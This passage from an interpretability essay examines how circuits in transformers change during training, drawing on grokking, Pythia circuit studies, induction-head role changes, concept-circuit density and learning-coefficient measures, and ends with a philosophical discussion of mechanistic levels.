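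Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a network's algorithm clearly changed while its behaviour on the training pairs stayed constant. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. It learned to answer those too only around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs). This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

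The final network used the "clock" algorithm, which treats numbers as angles. Its score for a candidate answer c is approximately

α₁ cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/113) + … + α₅ cos(2πk₅(a + b − c)/113)

with five whole-number frequencies k. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7. Then a + b − c is 113, so every cosine equals 1. For other answers the waves partly cancel.

The researchers then went back through training and measured the loss in two ways, once keeping only the five frequencies and once removing only them:

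| Epochs | Pairs it answers correctly | Loss on training pairs without the five frequencies | Loss with only the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | learns the training pairs | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | training pairs | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | learns the other pairs | levels off | keeps falling |

At first the network memorised answers and didn't use the five frequencies. The clock circuit then grew alongside the memorised answers for thousands of epochs. The sudden improvement came after this circuit had formed, when weight decay, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. After the first phase, the network's role on the training pairs hardly changed and its weights changed continuously, but it went from memorising to the clock algorithm. McCracken and colleagues treat several addition circuits as versions of one abstract algorithm, but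 even they would presumably count this as a change, because memorising isn't one of those versions.

### Stable algorithms with changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave the best-known argument that an algorithm can persist while the heads that implement it change. They looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, across 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head predicted the next item in a sequence such as "Thursday, Friday", but lost this behaviour late in training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

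To see whether the algorithm for the name task had changed, they worked it out at the final checkpoint. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this on so that the name movers ignore it, and the name movers copy the remaining name. For each step they then calculated

score = effect of ablating the heads for this step / effect of ablating everything that could influence it

If ablating the relevant heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by 3, and ablating everything reduced it by 5, the score would be 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable even while individual heads changed roles.

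This is good evidence that the same steps remained important once the circuit existed. But Tigges and colleagues tested only checkpoints where every type of head was already present, and only for the algorithm they had found at the end of training, so they would have missed an earlier algorithm that used other types of head. They also expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may behave differently. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies small transformers that do switch strategies during training, from taking answers from the context to relying more on their weights.

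### Where the old heads go

In June 2026, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in three models with about 1 billion active weights each: Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. A head counted if it attended to the right token at least 50 times as much as it would with evenly spread attention. The heads that passed when the circuit first appeared were compared with those that passed at the end:

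overlap = heads in both sets / heads in either set

The overlap was 0.33, 0.33 and 0.29. In OLMo it was low only because other heads joined later, but Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads. These circuits contain only a few heads, and Xu studied one training run per model, so the exact overlap matters less than the finding that strong heads lost their role.

Some of the heads that stopped looking like induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text says. Others became duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Xu ablated heads of both kinds at the end of training:

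| Heads | What happened to them | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| three in Pythia | induction head to sink | +0.3 |
| head 2 in layer 10 of OLMoE | induction head to sink | −0.3 |
| head 1 in layer 6 of OLMoE | induction head to duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| head 15 in layer 3 of OLMoE | duplicate-token head throughout | −3.2 |

Accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4–5% before ablation, so a drop of 3 points is large. When the circuit first formed, ablating the three Pythia heads had caused a drop of 10.2 points. Those heads had evidently since left the circuit, while the duplicate-token heads still contributed to it.

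Xu concludes that head 1 in layer 6 switched to a different step of the same circuit. This may be right, but finding the earlier occurrence is a step in the pointer algorithm, not in the standard one. OLMoE may therefore use both algorithms, or may have come to rely more on pointers during training. Ablating heads one at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

Other studies also find that heads change roles. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), many heads that ended up representing the task shown in a prompt's examples started out as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that the number of active heads in a model grew from 113 to 423 during training, and that specialised heads often became inactive again. But in a model with only 14 million weights, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found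 that induction heads remained induction heads throughout. Larger models may have more spare heads to take over a role, although Tigges and colleagues found that overall circuit membership fluctuated less in larger Pythia models.

### Circuits for newly learned concepts

The same question arises when developers train a finished model on new material. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts, such as dogs, and trained GPT-2 Large on facts about them. They then trained it on unrelated biographies, which made it forget some of the facts. For each concept, they extracted a circuit that preserved at least 70% of the model's performance on facts about it.

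One of their measures was density, the share of possible connections that a circuit contains. Concepts with denser circuits tended to be learned better and forgotten more strongly, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.46. Density rose while the model learned and levelled off after about five epochs. During the later training, it rose briefly and then declined. Density helps to predict forgetting. When the researchers replayed a small amount of old material to preserve other newly learned facts, accuracy was 22% if they chose the material by density and 12% if they chose it at random.

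But constant density doesn't show that a circuit stayed the same, because two circuits can be equally dense without sharing a single component. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that the proportions of different types of head stabilise after a circuit forms, but those proportions could also stay fixed while the heads exchange roles.

In another experiment, Yao, Li and colleagues compared the connections directly. They trained one copy of a model on one type of knowledge, such as what things are used for, and another copy on biographies. Then they trained both on the same second type, such as which categories things belong to. The more the first type had helped with the second, the less the two final circuits overlapped (a correlation of −0.76 across 20 pairs of types). Different training histories can therefore lead to different circuits for the same knowledge, so a circuit's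 position is a poor guide to what it does.

### Measuring change without naming a circuit

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms during training, often without first identifying a circuit. Its best-known measure is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how tightly the data constrain the weights. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is less than ε higher shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

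Let u and v be the changes in two weights, where the allowed settings raise the loss by at most ε. If the loss rises by u² + v², the allowed settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If it rises by (u + v)², a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other. The allowed settings near the trained ones then form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. The coefficient is lower in the second case because the loss constrains only one direction instead of two.

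Researchers can calculate the local learning coefficient, λ, for a single head by varying only that head's weights. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), the λ curves for different heads started out similar during training and then diverged in ways that matched the heads' types. But λ is a single number, so two heads with the same λ may do different things.

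In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (November 2026) tested whether the curvature of the loss around a component's weights follows the component's causal importance. They measured all 144 heads and MLPs of Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints, on a task of closing nested brackets. Changes in curvature between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in causal effect, though much of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. If curvature fell for head A while it rose for head B, this would suggest that B was taking over A's role, but Ji and colleagues accept that geometry alone can't identify the computation involved.

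Susceptibilities carry more information about roles. They measure how a component responds to small changes in how often particular kinds of text appear in the data, so each head has a profile instead of a single number. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used these profiles to identify the heads of the induction circuit in four small models trained from different random weights. In *Patterning* (2026), increasing the share of repeated patterns in the training data made the corresponding susceptibilities rise earlier and more steeply. Profiles could therefore help find the head that has taken over a role. But they also match heads in separately trained models, so a match doesn't show that anything persisted.

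### Can components of different checkpoints be at the same level?

On Craver's original criterion, two components are at the same level only if they belong to the same mechanism. Early A and late B can therefore be at the same level only if the early and late circuits are one mechanism. If circuits are identified by continuity, they are one mechanism, and A and B are parts it had at different times, like a ship's old and new planks. If circuits are identified by position, they are two mechanisms, and A and B are not at the same level. Craver's later view doesn't help much, because it implies only that A and B are not at different levels, which is true of almost any two heads in any two networks.

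Comparing the two heads by role and algorithm is more useful, and it does not assume that one mechanism lasted. Each head is one level below its own circuit, and each carries the subject's number to the verb. Heads from separately trained networks can be compared the same way. The comparison shows that the two heads have corresponding places in two part-whole hierarchies, and saying so would be clearer than saying they are at the same level.

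We can't make this comparison when the early checkpoint has no such mechanism. At step 512, every Pythia model that Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so none showed subject-verb agreement. Head B already existed but wasn't yet part of an agreement mechanism, so it had no level in one. We can still correctly identify the later head's predecessor by position and continuity, but matching by role or algorithm correctly gives no counterpart.

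Circuit-finding methods return a circuit whether or not the model can do the task, so finding one early in training doesn't show that the model has learned the task. If the model performs badly, a circuit that preserves 70% of its performance preserves very little. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from these early checkpoints are generally not meaningful. If such a circuit shares few heads with the final one, that is not evidence that the mechanism's parts changed.

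A mechanism may be partly formed for a long stretch of training before it is complete. Xu followed the head that became the strongest induction head in Pythia-1B. Its outputs became much more varied by about 0.5 billion tokens, but it didn't pass the test for an induction head until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. The more varied outputs show that something in the head had changed, but not what the head was doing.

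Whether the clock circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network was already a mechanism at epoch 5,000 depends on the phenomenon being explained. The circuit was beginning to contribute to the network's answers for training pairs, so it was a component of the mechanism for those answers. The network still failed on most other pairs, so it did not yet have a mechanism for adding numbers in general.
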